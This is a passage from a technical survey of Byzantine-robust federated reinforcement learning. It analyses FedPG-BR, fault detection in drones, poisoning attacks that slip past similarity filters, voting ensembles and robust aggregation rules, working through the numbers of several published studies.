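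With noisy gradients the attack can pass earlier. If $\sigma$ really is an upper bound, $\sigma^2$ is at least the single-episode variance *v*, so with $\delta$ at 0.6 and ten clients, the first threshold is at least 5.3 times the typical length of the noise, $\sqrt{v/B}$. When the noise is as long as the true gradient, a gradient multiplied by −2.5 typically lies about 4.4 gradient lengths from an honest one, so it would usually pass. At this noise level, a strict cosine test would reject many honest clients, because their expected cosine with each other is only 0.5.

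### The server's own episodes

After filtering, the server has an average gradient $\mu$. Instead of taking one step along it, the server takes several, *B*/*b* on average, and collects *b* fresh episodes of its own for each. The policy changes with every step, so $\mu$ gradually goes out of date. If $\theta_0$ is the policy at the start of the round and $\theta_n$ the policy after *n* steps, the server steps along

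$$v_n = \mu + \frac{1}{b}\sum_{j=1}^{b}\Big[g(\tau_j \mid \theta_n) - \omega_j\, g(\tau_j \mid \theta_0)\Big], \qquad \omega_j = \frac{p(\tau_j \mid \theta_0)}{p(\tau_j \mid \theta_n)}.$$

The bracket estimates how much the gradient has changed since the start of the round. Both terms use the same episode $\tau_j$, so most of its random variation cancels, which is why this is called variance reduction. The episode came from the new policy, so the factor $\omega_j$ gives more weight to episodes that were more likely under the old one.

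The earlier policy goes right for a return of 10 or left for a return of 2, with a baseline of 6. In this example, the first step raises its probability of going right from 50 to 60 per cent, which lowers its true gradient from 2 to 1.92.

| Server's episode | Gradient at new policy | Gradient at old policy | Weight | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes right (60%) | 1.6 | 2 | 0.83 | −0.07 |
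| Goes left (40%) | 2.4 | 2 | 1.25 | −0.10 |

The average correction is −0.08, which equals the change from 2 to 1.92. Either episode alone gives nearly the right answer, whereas a fresh gradient from one episode would have been 1.6 or 2.4.

The correction doesn't protect the server from bad clients. If they had moved $\mu$ from 2 to −1, the server would step along about −1.08, because it uses its own episodes only to measure the change since the start of the round. Every step in the round would have the same error.

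FedPG-BR needs a server with its own copy of the environment, as a method with a trusted gradient would. The server collects about *B* episodes per round, as many as one client. It could use them to compute a trusted gradient and compare the clients' gradients with it, as FLTrust does, but FedPG-BR does not make this comparison.

### What the convergence theorem guarantees

After *T* rounds, the method outputs the policy $\tilde\theta_a$ from a randomly chosen round. The main theorem of Fan and colleagues limits the expected squared length of its gradient:

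$$\mathbb{E}\|\nabla J(\tilde\theta_a)\|^2 \le \frac{2\Psi\,[J^* - J_0]}{T B^{1/3}} + \frac{8\sigma^2}{(1-\alpha)^2 K B} + \frac{96\,\alpha^2\sigma^2 V}{(1-\alpha)^2 B}.$$

Here $J^*$ is the best possible expected return, $J_0$ is the expected return of the initial policy, and $\Psi$ combines constants that limit how sharply the objective and the importance weights can change. The first term is the improvement still to be made, which shrinks with more rounds. The second is sampling noise, which shrinks as more clients contribute. The third is the damage from bad clients that get past the filter. A correction in the appendix multiplies the right-hand side by four.

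The third term shrinks only with larger batches. For ten clients, three of them bad, and 48 episodes each, the second term is about $0.03\sigma^2$ and the third about $7.9\sigma^2$. With the corrected factor of four, each client would need about 2,050 episodes per round to bring the third term down to $\sigma^2$. The CartPole experiments had a limit of 5,000 episodes for all of training. Because the clients' environments are identical, larger batches can in principle remove this error completely, which they could not do for error from heterogeneity.

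A client training alone has no third term, and its second term is $8\sigma^2/B$. For the federation with three bad clients, the second and third terms add up to nearly 50 times that amount, so the theorem doesn't show that a client gains by joining. At 48 episodes per round, the federation has a better guarantee than a lone client only if fewer than roughly 5 per cent of its clients are bad. The weak guarantee may reflect loose constants more than real damage from bad clients, since the federation did much better than a lone client in the experiments.

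Fan and colleagues also derive how many episodes each client needs before the expected squared gradient is at most $\epsilon$:

$$O\!\left(\frac{1}{\epsilon^{5/3}K^{2/3}} + \frac{\alpha^{4/3}}{\epsilon^{5/3}}\right).$$

To make the theorem's first term small enough, *T* must grow as $1/(\epsilon B^{1/3})$, so the total number of episodes per client, *TB*, grows as $B^{2/3}/\epsilon$. The second term requires a batch of order $1/(\epsilon K)$, and the third a batch of order $\alpha^2/\epsilon$. Substituting these batch sizes into $B^{2/3}/\epsilon$ gives the two parts of the formula.

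With no bad clients, each of ten clients needs about 22 per cent as many episodes as a client training alone. With a fixed share of bad clients, adding clients reduces only the first part, so the benefit levels off. Plain REINFORCE needs on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ episodes, which is more when $\epsilon$ is small.

The proof applies to a slightly different algorithm from the one in the experiments. It assumes that the server collects one episode per step and moves directly along the gradient. In the experiments, the server collected 4, 8 or 16 episodes per step and used Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step for each parameter.

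### Tests with bad clients

Fan and colleagues tested FedPG-BR on CartPole, LunarLander and HalfCheetah, with ten runs per setting. When all clients were honest, three clients learned faster than one, and ten learned faster than three. They then made three of the ten clients bad and compared FedPG-BR with two methods that average all gradients.

| Bad clients | Plain averaging | FedPG-BR |
|---|---|---|
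| Send random vectors | Worse than one client alone | Close to ten honest clients |
| Act at random | Fails to learn on all three tasks | Close to ten honest clients |
| Multiply their gradient by −2.5 | Fails on CartPole and LunarLander, worse than one client alone on HalfCheetah | Close to ten honest clients |

The result for reversed gradients is good evidence that the filter worked. If the server had accepted the reversed gradients, they would have cancelled the honest clients' gradients, so the server must have rejected most of them for much of training. The true gradient was therefore probably large compared with the threshold until the policies had become good.

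Random vectors are a much easier test. Fang and colleagues gave each coordinate a variance of 1,000, and their CartPole network has roughly 390 parameters, so a typical noise vector has a length of about 600. The filter's first threshold in their set-up is about 0.09, so almost any check on length would catch such a vector.

The harm done by random actions depends on the set-up. Jordan and colleagues made 3 of 13 clients act at random and found almost no effect on plain averaging in CartPole, where Fan and colleagues had seen plain averaging fail. In LunarLander, it failed in both studies. The studies differed in both the share of bad clients and the learning algorithm, so the cause of the disagreement is unclear.

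Fan and colleagues also designed three colluding attackers that know how the filter works. They average their own honest gradients to estimate the true gradient, and estimate $\sigma$ as half the largest distance between any two of these gradients. All three send the same vector, shifted from the average by three times the estimated $\sigma$. On all three tasks, FedPG-BR did only slightly worse under this attack than with ten honest clients, and clearly better than one client alone.

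This attack is weaker than it sounds because the attackers measure distances between gradients that are already averages over *B* episodes. Their estimate of $\sigma$ is therefore only about $0.7\sqrt{v/B}$, and they shift their vector by about $2.1\sqrt{v/B}$. If $\sigma$ is a true bound, the first threshold is at least $5.3\sqrt{v/B}$, so they shift by less than half the distance the threshold allows. Fan and colleagues don't say which direction the attackers shift in, although a shift against the true gradient would do the most harm.

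In a final test, three of the ten clients shifted every coordinate by 0.18 standard deviations, using an attack from supervised learning that stays within the normal spread of gradients. It barely affected FedPG-BR. But this shift moves the average by only about 0.05 standard deviations, while sampling noise typically moves it by about 0.3. The shift could add up over hundreds of rounds, but plain averaging might have withstood it too, and the study reports no test of plain averaging against this attack.

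### Hardware faults

Wan and colleagues studied accidental faults in more detail. Besides the maze experiments, they flipped bits while four simulated drones fine-tuned a shared policy for avoiding obstacles. Late faults did more damage than early ones, as in the mazes. Adding drones made the system more resilient. Less frequent communication made drone faults more harmful, because the faulty drone received correct parameters less often, but made server faults less harmful.

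The damage also depends on how the hardware stores numbers. Wan and colleagues compared three 16-bit formats in trained policies and found that the one with the widest range was the most vulnerable. One flipped bit can change a weight from 0.1 to about 512 in that format, but only to about 8 in the format with the narrowest range, where a flip in the last bit changes the weight by 1/2,048.

A distance filter should handle such faults well when they occur in a client's update, because a large error moves the update far from the centre and a tiny one that passes has little effect. Neither study tested this. A filter on the server also can't correct faults in the server's own copy of the policy or in the policy it sends out, and those faults did the most damage.

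Wan and colleagues instead detect faults from falling returns. In the mazes, the system flags a possible fault if a client's return drops by more than 25 per cent for 50 episodes in a row. If only one client is affected, it receives a saved copy of the policy from the server. If more than half are affected, the server goes back to its own last saved copy. This kept the success rate above 96 per cent.

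The method compares each client with its own past, so it doesn't flag a client just because its environment is unusual. But it takes at least 50 episodes to react and relies on clients to report their returns honestly, so it is better suited to detecting faults than attacks.

For trained policies, Wan and colleagues skip calculations with any weight more than 10 per cent outside its layer's normal range. This multiplied the success rate under faults in the mazes by 3.3 and the drones' flight distance by 1.4. Their protection added less than 2.7 per cent to running time. Tripling the hardware, the traditional solution, adds weight and power use. They estimate that it would make a small DJI Spark drone's safe flight distance 87.8 per cent shorter than their method would.

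### Variance reduction and identical environments

Fan and colleagues name two main limits. The first is that their framework works only with variance-reduced policy gradient methods, since they regard controlling the variance as the key to the noise bound. This seems to limit the proof more than the filter. Clients send ordinary averaged gradients, and the variance-reduced steps come after the filtering, so a server could filter the gradients in the same way and then take a single step. The filter would be harder to adapt to clients that send parameter changes after many local steps, because the formula for the first threshold assumes an average of independent errors around one true gradient.

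The second limit, the assumption that clients have identical environments, is more serious. Suppose $\sigma$ is 1 and, ignoring noise, eight honest clients have the gradient (1, 0) while two in an unusual environment have (0, 1). These gradients are 1.41 apart. With 32 episodes per client and the largest $\delta$ the proof permits, the first threshold is 1.61 and every client passes. With 48 episodes, the threshold is 1.34 and the server rejects the two unusual clients. If four of the ten clients were unusual, only six would pass, so the fallback would run with a threshold of 2 and the server would accept all ten. The filter can therefore reject a small honest minority but accept a larger one.

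Jordan and colleagues kept the assumption of identical environments. Fang and colleagues tested FedPG-BR in what they call a heterogeneous environment, adding zero-mean random noise to the clients' rewards. If they drew new noise at every step, it averages out over episodes and all clients still have the same true gradient, so the test made the gradients noisier without making the clients' environments different.

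## Attacks shaped to pass a similarity test

A distance filter has to accept some variation between gradients because of sampling noise, and an attacker can stay within that limit. FedPG-BR gives full weight to every gradient within its threshold distance of a central one, including a malicious client's. The damage in one round is small, but the server tests each round separately, so an attacker can push in the same direction every time and the damage can accumulate.

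### How small errors add up

Suppose ten clients train a policy with two parameters, and the true gradient is (1, 0). Each honest gradient has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 in each coordinate. Even a server that knew the true gradient and accepted every gradient within a distance of 2 from it would reject about one honest client in seven, so it can hardly use a smaller threshold. Three malicious clients send (1, 1). Their gradients are 1 away from the true gradient, so they pass the test, and they are closer to it than those of about 60 per cent of honest clients.

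If the server accepts all ten, the average is (1, 0.3) plus noise. With a step size of 0.1, a hundred rounds take the policy from (0, 0) to about (10, 3) instead of (10, 0). The honest clients' random errors typically move the second parameter by about 0.3 in that time, because they mostly cancel. The total effect of a persistent error grows in proportion to the number of rounds, while that of random errors grows with the square root of the number of rounds.

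The drift stops if the honest gradients oppose it strongly enough. Suppose the return falls as the second parameter, *y*, moves away from 0, so that honest gradients have a component −*ky*, where *k* is the curvature of the return in that direction. The bad clients can send 1 more than that, so the average is 0.3 − *ky* and the drift ends at *y* = 0.3/*k*. The lost return is then *ky*²/2, or 0.045/*k*, so the attack does most harm in directions where the return changes slowly. The policy loses only 0.045 with *k* = 1, but with *k* = 0.01 it drifts to *y* = 30 over a few thousand rounds and loses 4.5.

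Real policies rarely have such a simple objective. Fang and colleagues point out that the objective usually has many local optima, so a drifting policy can settle in a bad one. Once the policy is close enough to a bad optimum, the honest clients' gradients lead it there even if the attacker stops.

### Turning the update

Many earlier attacks try to move the combined update as far as possible. If *A* is the combined update without the attack and *A′* is the one with it, they maximise $\|A - A'\|$. The Normalized attack of Fang and colleagues instead maximises

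$$\left\|\frac{A}{\|A\|}-\frac{A'}{\|A'\|}\right\| = 2\sin\frac{\varphi}{2},$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the two. Dividing each update by its length leaves only its direction, so the result is 0 if both point the same way and 2 if they point in opposite directions.

If the earlier example had no noise and the server accepted any gradient within 2 of (1, 0), the three bad clients could move the average by up to 0.6 in any direction.

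| Bad clients send | Average | Distance moved | Angle turned |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | (1.6, 0) | 0.6 | 0° |
| (−1, 0) | (0.4, 0) | 0.6 | 0° |
| (1, 2) | (1, 0.6) | 0.6 | 31° |
| (−0.2, 1.6) | (0.64, 0.48) | 0.6 | 37° |

All the rows are equally good to an attacker that maximises distance, but they affect the step differently. The first lengthens it in the right direction, the second only shortens it, and the last turns it by 37 degrees, the most this threshold allows. The best push is backwards as well as sideways, because a sideways push turns the step further when its forward component is shorter.

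If a share $\alpha$ of the clients are bad and the threshold is *T*, they can move the average by up to $\alpha T$. The largest angle $\varphi$ by which they can turn it satisfies $\sin\varphi = \alpha T/\|m\|$, where *m* is the true gradient. With 30 per cent of clients bad, this angle is 17 degrees when the true gradient is as long as the threshold and 37 degrees when it is half as long. If the true gradient is shorter than 0.3 times the threshold, the attackers can reverse the average. The true gradient shrinks as training succeeds, so a fixed threshold gives attackers more power later in training.

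Fang and colleagues find only an approximate solution, so a better search might produce a more damaging attack. Their attack starts with the honest direction, adds an equal push to every parameter against the sign of its average gradient, and then adjusts the strength of the push and the length of the result. Fang and colleagues tried three kinds of push and found FedPG-BR particularly vulnerable to this one. Judging from the table, this may be because the sign push turns the average sideways as well as pushing it backwards. A push exactly opposite to the gradient only slows training unless it is strong enough to reverse it. If the gradient's coordinates are roughly normally distributed, a sign push of length 1 has a component of about 0.8 opposite to the gradient and about 0.6 perpendicular to it.

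The attacker knows the aggregation rule, so it can predict what the server would do with each candidate update. It also needs an estimate of the honest result. If it can't see the other clients' updates, it uses the gradients its own clients would have sent if they were honest, which is often good enough. If the attacker controls nine of 30 clients and the noise-to-signal ratio is 9, the average of those nine gradients has an expected cosine of about 0.81 with the average of all 30 honest gradients.

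### Results on three control tasks

Fang and colleagues trained 30 clients, nine of them malicious, on CartPole, LunarLander and Inverted Pendulum, a version of pole balancing in which the policy chooses how hard to push. The score is the average reward over ten test episodes, which in CartPole is the average number of steps the pole stays up, up to 500.

| Task | Aggregation rule | Attacker's knowledge | No attack | Normalized attack |
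|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | FedPG-BR | Full | 500 | 101.4 |
| CartPole | FedPG-BR | Partial | 500 | 242.6 |
| LunarLander | Coordinate-wise median | Full | 219.3 | −33.3 |

With partial knowledge, the attack still did about 65 per cent as much damage to FedPG-BR as with full knowledge. Chen and colleagues' objection that attackers can't realistically see honest updates therefore only partly reduces the concern about this attack.

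The Normalized attack was the only one that badly damaged FedPG-BR on all three tasks. Two earlier attacks had little success against FedPG-BR: Trim, which treats each parameter separately, and Shejwalkar, which maximises distance. The CartPole result doesn't contradict FedPG-BR's convergence theorem, because with 30 clients the proof requires at least 25 episodes per round from each, and these clients collected only 16.

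In another CartPole test, FedPG-BR, the median and the trimmed mean (which drops the extreme values of each coordinate before averaging) all remained vulnerable to an attack that began halfway through training. A client's good record therefore does not protect against a later attack. A detector such as GShield, which learns what is normal in the first few rounds, would learn from attackers while they were still behaving honestly.

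Fang and colleagues also tested FLAME in CartPole. FLAME clusters the updates, limits the length of those it keeps, and adds noise to the result. It was vulnerable when the clients trained a single policy, as was the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates). The same attacks failed when the server used FLAME to train several policies on separate groups of clients and had the policies vote on each action.

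### FLAME and FedPG-BR in a driving task

Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026) give more detailed results for FLAME in *Securing Autonomous Vehicle Systems via Twin-Aware Federated Reinforcement Learning*. They trained ten clients, two of them malicious, to control the acceleration and braking of simulated cars on a motorway. Without an attack, both FLAME and FedPG-BR avoided every collision. The table shows the percentage of test scenarios without a collision under five attacks.

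| Attack | What the bad clients send | FLAME | FedPG-BR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random vectors | 100 | 100 |
| History | Rescaled copies of their earlier gradients | 10.2 | 100 |
| LIE | Small changes that resemble normal variation | 29.2 | 100 |
| MinMax | A vector no further from any honest gradient than the two most distant honest ones are from each other | 12.0 | 13.8 |
| MinSum | A similar vector, with a limit on its total distance from the honest ones | 100 | 14.2 |

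FedPG-BR's threshold is meant to be at least as large as the distance between any two honest gradients, so that it doesn't reject honest clients. A MinMax vector is within the largest such distance of every honest gradient, so it gets past FedPG-BR whenever the centre is an honest gradient. FLAME's failures under LIE and MinMax probably have a similar cause, since a moderately shifted gradient doesn't stand out when the honest ones differ widely.

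These results conflict with the earlier finding that distance-based attacks do little to FedPG-BR, even though Minghong Fang worked on both studies. The tasks, networks and batch sizes differed, so the reason is unclear. The driving results also look erratic, since every score in the comparisons between rules is either 100 or below 30, and some are hard to explain. For example, when Zhang and colleagues reduced their defence, SecApp, to a majority distance test, it failed against an attack that sends hugely enlarged vectors, yet two such vectors among ten should never pass a test that requires each gradient to be close to more than half of the others.

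The full version of SecApp applies this test and then compares each gradient with the previous round's combined gradient. Zhang and colleagues varied the threshold of the first test:

| Threshold | No attack | Trim | MinSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 82.1 | 24.3 | 32.1 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 100 | 100 | 34.6 |
| 10 | 100 | 47.0 | 28.9 |

A loose threshold let attacks through, while the tightest one rejected so many honest gradients that cars crashed even without an attack. At a threshold of 1, SecApp rejected 2.5 per cent of honest clients without an attack. An operator would have trouble finding this setting in advance because it depends on the length and noise of the gradients. A threshold of 5 also looks just as good unless it is tested against MinSum. Zhang and colleagues didn't test SecApp against the Normalized attack.

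### Noisy rewards and different environments

When Fang and colleagues added noise to the CartPole rewards, FedPG-BR scored less than 100 under the Normalized attack, close to the 101.4 it scored without the noise. They write the noise as *N*(0, 0.1), but don't say whether they drew it at every step or once per client.

If they drew fresh noise $\varepsilon_h$ at every step, its average contribution to the policy gradient is

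$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Big(\sum_h \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_h \mid s_h)\Big)\Big(\sum_h \gamma^h \varepsilon_h\Big)\right] = 0,$$

because each $\varepsilon_h$ averages to zero whatever else happens in the episode. Only the variance rises, and not by much. A full CartPole episode has a discounted return of about 394, and if 0.1 is the variance, the noise adds a standard deviation of only about 5.6.

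If the noise were drawn once per client, the clients' gradients would differ in length but have the same direction. CartPole gives a reward of exactly 1 for every step, so adding a constant *c* to each reward multiplies a client's return, and therefore its gradient, by 1 + *c*. The lengths would typically vary by about 30 per cent. A gradient would reverse only if *c* were below −1, which happens less than once in a thousand draws.

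On either reading, the same policy is best for all honest clients, so the test doesn't show how the attack works when different policies suit different clients. Real differences between honest clients would probably help the attacker. In the earlier example of eight clients with the gradient (1, 0) and two with (0, 1), the server needs a threshold of 1.41 to accept everyone, even without noise. If 30 per cent of the clients in such a federation were malicious, they could turn the average gradient by about 30 degrees. With identical environments and no noise, the threshold could be close to zero, which would leave the attackers almost no room to change the average.

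### Changing only the influential parameters

An attacker can also leave most of its update unchanged. In 2025, Chengze Zhang, Jia Wang and Xianghui Cao proposed critical path poisoning for federated reinforcement learning. Zheng and Chen describe it as selectively perturbing the model's critical components.

A cosine over the whole update can miss such a change. Suppose a bad client takes its honest gradient, reverses some of the coordinates and multiplies them by *s*. If those coordinates hold a fraction *q* of the gradient's squared length, the cosine between the new vector and the old one is

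$$\frac{(1-q) - sq}{\sqrt{(1-q) + s^2 q}}.$$

Suppose an update has 10,000 coordinates of similar size, so that any 100 of them hold about 1 per cent of its squared length. A malicious client can reverse and triple 100 coordinates, and its update will still have a cosine similarity of 0.92 with the honest one and be only 4 per cent longer. If three of ten clients do this to the same 100 coordinates, the average in each becomes 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 times its honest value, and the policy moves the wrong way in all 100 parameters.

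Noise makes the change even harder to detect. If the gradients of two honest clients have an expected cosine of 0.5, a bad client that starts from its own noisy gradient has an expected cosine of about 0.46 with an honest client. A threshold that rejects the bad client would also reject a large share of honest clients unless the cosines varied very little.

A few parameters can greatly affect which action a network chooses. In a network that chooses between two actions, each action's score usually includes a bias, a number that is the same in every state. Where an action had a 50 per cent chance of being chosen, raising its bias by 3 increases that chance to 95 per cent.

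The attack is easier to detect if the influential parameters also have large gradients. If the 100 coordinates held 30 per cent of the gradient's squared length, reversing and tripling them would lower the cosine to about −0.11. Comparing layers separately would also make a concentrated change more visible. GShield compares only last-layer gradients, so it might detect a change there but would miss one in an earlier layer.

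### Fingerprints

Wang and colleagues did not test DeFRiS against either attack. Its sites exchange policy parameters, so an attacker would have to adapt the Normalized attack to change the direction of a site's policy update while keeping a similar fingerprint. This may not be difficult, because many different policies share the same fingerprint.

Critical path poisoning could be even harder to notice. Suppose an attacker changes a few weights that matter only for a rare kind of task, which makes up two of the last 100 decisions. If all 100 decisions had the same slopes before the attack, reversing the slopes for those two would shorten the fingerprint by 4 per cent but leave its direction unchanged, so the cosine would still be 1.

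The tests of SignGuard and TinyGuard used supervised learning, so they don't show how well either detector would catch these attacks on a policy. TinyGuard might catch the simplest versions. It measures how many entries of an update are near zero, and a strong sign push makes all the entries similar in size, whereas honest gradients usually have many near zero. It also measures the share of the total that comes from the largest entries, so it might detect 100 tripled values. The attacker could avoid this by flipping the signs of the values without enlarging them, but with three bad clients out of ten, the average in those coordinates would then fall to 0.4 times its honest value instead of changing sign.

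## Limiting harm without identifying anyone

Some defences limit how far a few clients can change the result, without trying to work out which clients are malicious. Because a detector produces false positives, it is worth using only if it protects the policy better than these defences do.

### Voting between separately trained policies

Fang and colleagues proposed a voting ensemble to defend against their own Normalized attack, which turns the combined update away from the honest direction. The server splits the clients into *K* groups by a hash of their ID numbers, and each group trains its own policy with its own aggregation rule. When the system is in use, each policy chooses an action for the current state. The system then takes the most common choice if the actions are discrete, such as left or right, or the geometric median if they are continuous, such as the strength of a push.

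A malicious client can influence only its own group's policy, so it can't spoil the episodes that the other groups collect.

Suppose that without an attack, action *x* gets $v_x$ votes in some state and the runner-up *y* gets $v_y$. Fang and colleagues proved that *x* still wins with up to

$$n' = \left\lfloor \frac{v_x - v_y - t}{2} \right\rfloor$$

malicious clients, where *t* is 1 if *y* would win a tie and 0 otherwise. In the worst case, each malicious client is in a different group and switches that group's vote from *x* to *y*, which reduces the lead by 2. With five groups, a 5–0 vote therefore withstands two malicious clients, a 4–1 vote withstands one, and a 3–2 vote withstands none.

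For continuous actions, let *w* be the largest distance between any group's action and the combined action before the attack. If the number of malicious clients $n'$ is less than *K*/2, the combined action moves by at most

$$\frac{2w(K-n')}{K-2n'}.$$

With five groups and two malicious clients, the limit is 6*w*. This is much looser than necessary when the action is a single number, because the geometric median is then the ordinary median. Two corrupted numbers out of five can't push the median outside the range of the other three, so it moves by at most *w*.

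Both theorems apply to one state at a time. Protecting a whole episode requires a large enough lead in every state the system reaches. Honest groups are most likely to split 3–2 where two actions are about equally good, so a changed vote there may do little harm.

In the experiments, the ensemble with FedPG-BR as the rule inside each of five groups raised the CartPole score under the Normalized attack from 101.4 to the maximum of 500. In Inverted Pendulum, clients that acted at random had reduced the score under a trimmed mean to 152.7, and the ensemble restored it to the maximum of 1,000.

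The theorems can't explain these results, because with five groups they cover at most two malicious clients, and the experiments had nine among 30. The vote alone would be enough only if three of the five groups had no malicious clients. If clients are assigned at random to groups of six, this happens about once in 6,500 divisions. The robust rule inside each group must therefore provide the rest of the protection. The results support this, because the ensemble remained vulnerable when the groups used plain averaging.

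If the rule inside each group withstands any malicious minority, as Fan and colleagues' limit for FedPG-BR suggests, a group of six can tolerate two malicious clients. The vote then fails only if three groups have at least three malicious clients each, which happens in 0.6 per cent of random divisions. But the Normalized attack defeated FedPG-BR when 30 per cent of clients were malicious, so a group with two malicious clients out of six, or 33 per cent, might also fail. In that case, most groups would survive in only about 20 per cent of divisions.

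Yet the ensemble scored as well as plain averaging does without an attack when Fang and colleagues used three, five or seven groups, and even when 40 per cent of clients were malicious. They don't report how many malicious clients each group had or how well each group's policy did alone. Damaged policies may make different mistakes, which could explain the result. If five policies each choose the right action 80 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, a majority is right 94 per cent of the time. Attackers could try to make the errors coincide by coordinating across groups, and a later attack targets such ensembles directly.

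Voting also has drawbacks. The system has to store five policies and run all of them for every decision. Each client still trains only one policy, but each policy learns from six clients instead of 30. At a noise-to-signal ratio of 9, this lowers the expected cosine between the average update and the true gradient from 0.88 to 0.63. Honest clients with unusual environments can also weaken the guarantee, because Fang and colleagues count a client that unintentionally behaves like an attacker towards the limit. With five groups, two such clients can reach that limit, leaving no guarantee against real attackers.

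### Agreement without a trusted server

The ensemble still relies on a server to run the groups. Jordan and colleagues removed it in DecByzPG, in which every client does the server's work for itself. One round has four steps:

1. The clients toss a shared virtual coin to decide whether to collect a large batch of *B* episodes or a small one of *b*. They can all get the same result without a server by starting a random number generator from the initial policy.
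2. Each client estimates the gradient. After a small batch, it estimates only how much the gradient has changed since the previous policy and adds this to its last step, much as FedPG-BR's server does.
3. Each client sends its estimate to all the others, combines the ones it receives with a robust aggregation rule, and updates its own policy.
4. The clients exchange their new policies several times and move them closer together.

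The last step is necessary because a malicious client can send different gradients to different clients. The well-behaved clients would then end the round with different policies, and their next gradients would no longer be comparable. Jordan and colleagues bring these policies closer together with a procedure called averaging agreement. $\kappa$ exchanges shrink the largest distance between the policies by a factor of at least $2^\kappa$, so three exchanges would reduce a distance of 0.8 to at most 0.1. The average of the policies may also move, but by at most a constant times the original largest distance.

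Agreement requires many messages. With 13 clients, each exchange takes 13 × 12 = 156 messages, each containing a complete policy. Ten exchanges plus the sharing of gradients would take 1,716 messages per round, compared with 26 using a server. The number of exchanges grows only logarithmically with the batch size, the number of clients and the required accuracy.

For *n* clients, a share $\alpha$ of them bad and below a quarter, Jordan and colleagues proved that after *T* rounds

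$$\mathbb{E}\|\nabla J\|^2 \le \frac{4\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi_0]}{\eta T} + \frac{C\sigma^2}{B}\left(\alpha + \frac{1}{n}\right) + O(2^{-\kappa}).$$

$\Phi_0$ measures how far training has to go at the start, $\sigma^2$ is an upper bound on the variance of a single-episode gradient, and *C* is a constant. The middle term includes both sampling noise and the damage from bad clients, and larger batches shrink both. The overall bound holds for slightly fewer clients than there are honest ones, so a few honest clients may still end up with a poor policy.

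The proof also assumes that a bad client can't alter its own stored policy. Otherwise, a client that is bad in one round and honest in the next could still have a corrupted policy after it recovers. The bit flips that Wan and colleagues studied could break this assumption if they hit a client's memory.

Removing the server also makes learning slower in theory. To bring the gradient's length down to $\epsilon$ with a fixed share of bad clients, each client needs on the order of $1/\epsilon^4$ episodes. With a trusted server, the corresponding method by Jordan and colleagues needs $1/(\sqrt{n}\,\epsilon^3)$. A client that trains alone with the same variance reduction needs $1/\epsilon^3$, so the theorem doesn't show that joining the federation helps when the share of bad clients is fixed. It does show that adding clients helps if the number of bad ones stays the same.

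In experiments with three bad clients out of 13, DecByzPG learned faster than a client alone in both CartPole and LunarLander, and nearly as fast as plain averaging did without an attack. The attackers acted at random, sent large noise, or chose vectors that cancelled the honest gradients. Three attackers can cancel ten honest gradients only if each sends about -3.3 times the honest average, which is easy to distinguish from an honest gradient. None of these attacks depends on sending different messages to different clients, which is the attack the agreement step was built to stop, so the tests provide little evidence about whether that step works.

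BR-DeFedRL (2024), whose name stands for Byzantine-robust decentralised federated reinforcement learning, is another method without a server.

### Averaging out the noise before combining

A robust aggregation rule can be only as accurate as the honest updates are similar. Ganesh, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Global Convergence Guarantees for Federated Policy Gradient Methods with Adversaries*, made the updates more similar by having each client combine all its past gradients. Their method, Res-NHARPG, uses a trusted server, but the server doesn't need any episodes of its own. In round *t*, a client sends

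$$d_t = \left(1-\frac{1}{t}\right)(d_{t-1} + v_t) + \frac{1}{t}\,g_t,$$

where $g_t$ is its new gradient estimate and $v_t$ estimates how much the true gradient has changed since the last round. The result is an average of *t* estimates, each corrected for later changes in the policy. Its noise shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$. If the corrections added no noise and the true gradient stayed the same length, a noise-to-signal ratio of 9 would fall to 1/9 after 81 rounds. An attacker would then have much less room to hide, and a detector could benefit from the same averaging.

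The server combines these vectors with a robust rule and takes a step of fixed length in the resulting direction. Ganesh and colleagues describe each rule by a number $\lambda$. Whatever the *f* bad clients send, the distance between the rule's result and the average of the honest clients' vectors is at most $\lambda$ times the largest distance between any two of those honest clients' vectors. The table gives $\lambda$ for ten clients and a policy with more than 40 parameters.

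| Rule | No bad clients | Three bad clients |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum diameter averaging | 0 | 0.9 |
| Trimmed mean | 0 | 2.3 |
| Mean around medians | 0 | 4.5 |
| Geometric median | 2 | 2.1 |
| Krum | 2 | 2.3 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 3.2 | 3.8 |

A value of 0 means that the rule reduces to the plain average when the server expects no bad clients. Minimum diameter averaging has the best guarantee. It finds the set of *n* − *f* vectors with the smallest maximum distance between any two, and averages them. The search is easy with three bad clients out of ten, because there are only 120 sets to check, but with nine out of 30 there are 14 million.

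For the best rules, Ganesh and colleagues proved that each client needs on the order of

$$\frac{1}{n\epsilon^2}\left(1+\frac{f^2}{n}\right)$$

episodes, ignoring logarithms, to bring the expected return within $\epsilon$ of the best possible, apart from a fixed error that depends on how flexible the policy is. This is a stronger kind of guarantee than a limit on the gradient. The formula also shows when bad clients start to matter. With 100 clients, ten bad ones double the number of episodes, and 30 multiply it by ten.

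Two conditions weaken this result for neural networks. Ganesh and colleagues list the trimmed mean and the mean around medians among the best rules, but the $\lambda$ of both rules grows with the number of parameters until it reaches a limit set by the number of clients. For a large network and a few dozen clients, the formula above holds only for minimum diameter averaging. The proof also requires every change in the parameters to affect the policy's action probabilities. A network that gives each action a score and a bias doesn't meet this condition, because adding the same number to all the biases leaves the probabilities unchanged.

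Ganesh and colleagues tested the method with ten clients, three of which sent noise, acted at random or reversed their gradients. In CartPole, all six rules reached the maximum score within 1,000 episodes. In Inverted Pendulum, only minimum diameter averaging did so under every attack, which fits its low $\lambda$. They didn't test an attack designed to turn the combined direction, the only thing an attacker can change when the step length is fixed.

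### Combining values instead of gradients

Clients can also share estimates of how good each action is. Q-learning keeps a table with one entry, $Q(s,a)$, for each pair of state and action. The entry estimates the return from taking action *a* in state *s* and acting as well as possible afterwards. Maity and Mitra (2026) developed a robust federated version in *Learning from Unreliable Trajectories*.

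The server sends the current table to all clients. Each client then acts in its environment for a fixed number of steps without changing the table. Whenever it takes action *a* in state *s*, it records the reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, according to the table. It averages these records for each entry and sends the averages to the server. The server then moves each entry towards the trimmed mean of the clients' averages for that entry.

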